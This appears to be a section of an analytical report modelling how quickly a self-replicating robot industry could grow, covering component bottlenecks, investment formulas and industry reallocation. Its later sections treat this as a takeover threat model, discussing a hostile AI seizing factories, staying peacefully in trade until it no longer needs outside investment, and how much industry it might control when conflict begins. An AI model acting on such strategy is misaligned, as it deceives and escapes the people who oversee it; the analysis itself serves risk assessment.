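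To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers. These numbers are small for a large economy, so labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Companies could train the operating staff during construction.

Precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, could be harder to get. The robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so even if humanoid makers got all of them, either type would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

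More dexterous robots would lower the limit. Tesla's latest Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that widespread use of such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. That would reduce the limit to about 170,000 humanoids a year. But many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs need only simple grippers.

If the supply of reducers grew, shortages of other parts would soon limit how many robots could be built. Current production of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and joint position, would support about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Current production of the specialised screws that convert rotation into straight-line movement would support 1.5 million.

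Suppliers can expand, however. Reducers require much less precision than computer chips and don't need clean rooms. Existing plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a large jump in demand.

Given these limits, they estimate that if demand jumps at the end of 2027, when production is about 200,000 humanoids a year, output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, while more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

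At $30,000 each, even 10 million humanoids would cost only $300 billion, less than 0.1% of the world's $400 trillion in capital. A world producing millions of robots a year could still have a very small self-replicating industry, or none.

### A base that outsiders pay for

As a robot industry reinvested its own output, investors could also keep buying it machines, materials and buildings. Binder expects large amounts of capital to flow into automated factories once AI can do the work of people, because such factories would cost little more than ordinary ones and pay no wages.

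A simple model shows how much this helps. Let Y be ordinary human output per year, which stays constant, and K the robot industry's capital. Each year outsiders invest a fraction i of human output, and the industry's own capital grows at the rate g. Capital therefore increases at the rate

gK + iY

If the industry starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose it takes k units of capital to produce one unit of output a year. The robot industry then matches ordinary human output when K reaches kY. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

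**T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)**

For the American economy, k is about 3. The United States invests about 13% of GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. That share is a rough upper limit for i, because the rest of the economy mostly makes consumer goods and services that a robot industry couldn't use.

With a growth rate g of 0.56 and investment i of 13% of GDP, gk/i is 12.9, and the robot industry matches ordinary human output after 4.7 years. This takes 9.2 years if investment is 1% of GDP and 13.3 years if it is 0.1%. Binder gives rounded figures of about five years for 13% and about twelve for 0.1%. The twelve-year figure is consistent with a growth rate slightly above 0.6. Cutting investment 130-fold lengthens the wait less than threefold because the wait depends on i only through a logarithm.

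The 13% case is optimistic because that money also replaces the human economy's worn-out buildings and machines, so human output would start to shrink if all of it went to robots. But a k of 3 is probably too high, since it includes houses, shops and offices. An industry that grows at a rate of 0.56 by reinvesting all its net output must produce at least 0.56 units of output for each unit of capital, so its k can be at most about 1.8. A k of 1.8 would shorten each wait by a little under a year.

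### Changing what the economy makes

The formula assumes that investors can turn any part of their spending into useful machines. In practice, the economy must first change what it makes, so Binder expects the first doubling of energy production to take about four years. The model behind that estimate follows 71 American industries from their current output towards the mix that grows fastest. It assumes full automation from the first day, keeps people's consumption at its present level, and includes no new production methods.

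In the model, a planner decides which industries should expand at each moment. The best plan depends very little on what the planner wants to produce in the end. Whether the goal is electricity or shoes, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the quickest route to a distant place often starts with a detour to the motorway.

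Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since it is tiny now compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take much longer because they are already a large part of the economy and new power plants need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so utility output is a reasonable measure of the whole economy's size. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of their starting output.

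| Assumptions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at central cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, plants running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years, and the second takes only 1.4 to 1.9 more. By the third, the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate.

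Binder thinks construction delays would average 0.3 to 0.5 years in an economy that builds around the clock, which would lengthen the fastest first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the economy also invested only half its output, with a half-year delay, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With 30% of output invested and a one-year delay, the first would take 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% makes little difference, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't use the money any faster.

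Taking over existing equipment doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but reusing them saves at most a few months in the model, because people need most of what this capital produces and housing is useless for making machine tools. A hostile AI could ignore people's needs, so it might gain more from seizing factories than it does in the model, but the housing would still be useless for making machine tools.

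These results could be too fast or too slow. Investors might hesitate at first, and robot builders would need time to learn. But by the time full automation is possible, the economy will probably have already shifted some production towards robots and machinery, which would shorten the first doubling.

The build-up would also be easy to notice. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods. More people might move into factory jobs during the boom. Governments would see these changes well before the robot industry matched human output, though they might welcome them.

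### Losing access to the human economy

A young robot industry would probably depend on outsiders for most of its growth and some of its parts. If a conflict cut off this support, the industry would have to grow from what it already had.

Suppose a self-replicating robot industry started with enough capital to produce 0.1% of ordinary human output. Growing at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year, it would take ln(1,000) ÷ 0.56, or 12.3 years, to match human output. Continued outside investment of 1% of GDP would shorten this to 8.9 years, and investment of 13% would shorten it to 4.7 years. At 13%, the starting capital hardly matters, because investors would add the same amount within days.

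So the timing of the break matters a great deal. The table shows an industry that starts from nothing and receives 13% of GDP a year until people cut it off.

| Years of outside investment | Robot output when cut off, as a share of ordinary human output | Total years until the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 16% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 34% | 4.9 |
| Never cut off | – | 4.7 |

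Ending trade after six months would delay the crossover by more than two years, while ending it after three years would delay the crossover by about three months. An AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep trading peacefully, as the one in *AI 2027* does, until it no longer needed outside investment.

The table assumes that the industry can make all its own parts and has the right mix of equipment. If it had plenty of robots but too few power plants or machine tools, its growth would slow while it corrected the mix. In peacetime it could buy what it lacked. If it still depended on imported chips or gears, blocking one essential import could slow its growth more than ending all outside investment would slow the growth of a self-sufficient industry.

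### How much an AI might control

Nobody knows how much industry an AI would control when a conflict began, so the calculation has to take that share as an input, ranging from 0.01% to 10% of ordinary human output. The low end is smaller than industrial robots' current share of world capital. The high end is roughly what a robot industry would reach after a year and a half of investment at 13% of GDP, if the AI controlled the whole industry.

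The table assumes a growth rate of 0.56 a year, no trade and no attacks. The last column assumes that people complete a tenfold surge in the same kind of output.

| Share the AI controls | Years to match ordinary human output | Years to match a tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.01% | 16.4 | 20.6 |

The range spans more than twelve years, so the starting share can matter a lot when growth is slow and the share is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. If the industry doubled every six months, the same range would span five years. If the industry ran its plants around the clock, it would grow at a rate of 0.79, and every figure in the table would fall by about 30%.

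A factory that follows an AI's production plans but needs people to repair its machines doesn't count towards the AI's share. The capital that the AI could keep running on its own might be a small fraction of what it managed in peacetime, and the only way to find out how small would be to do without human workers.
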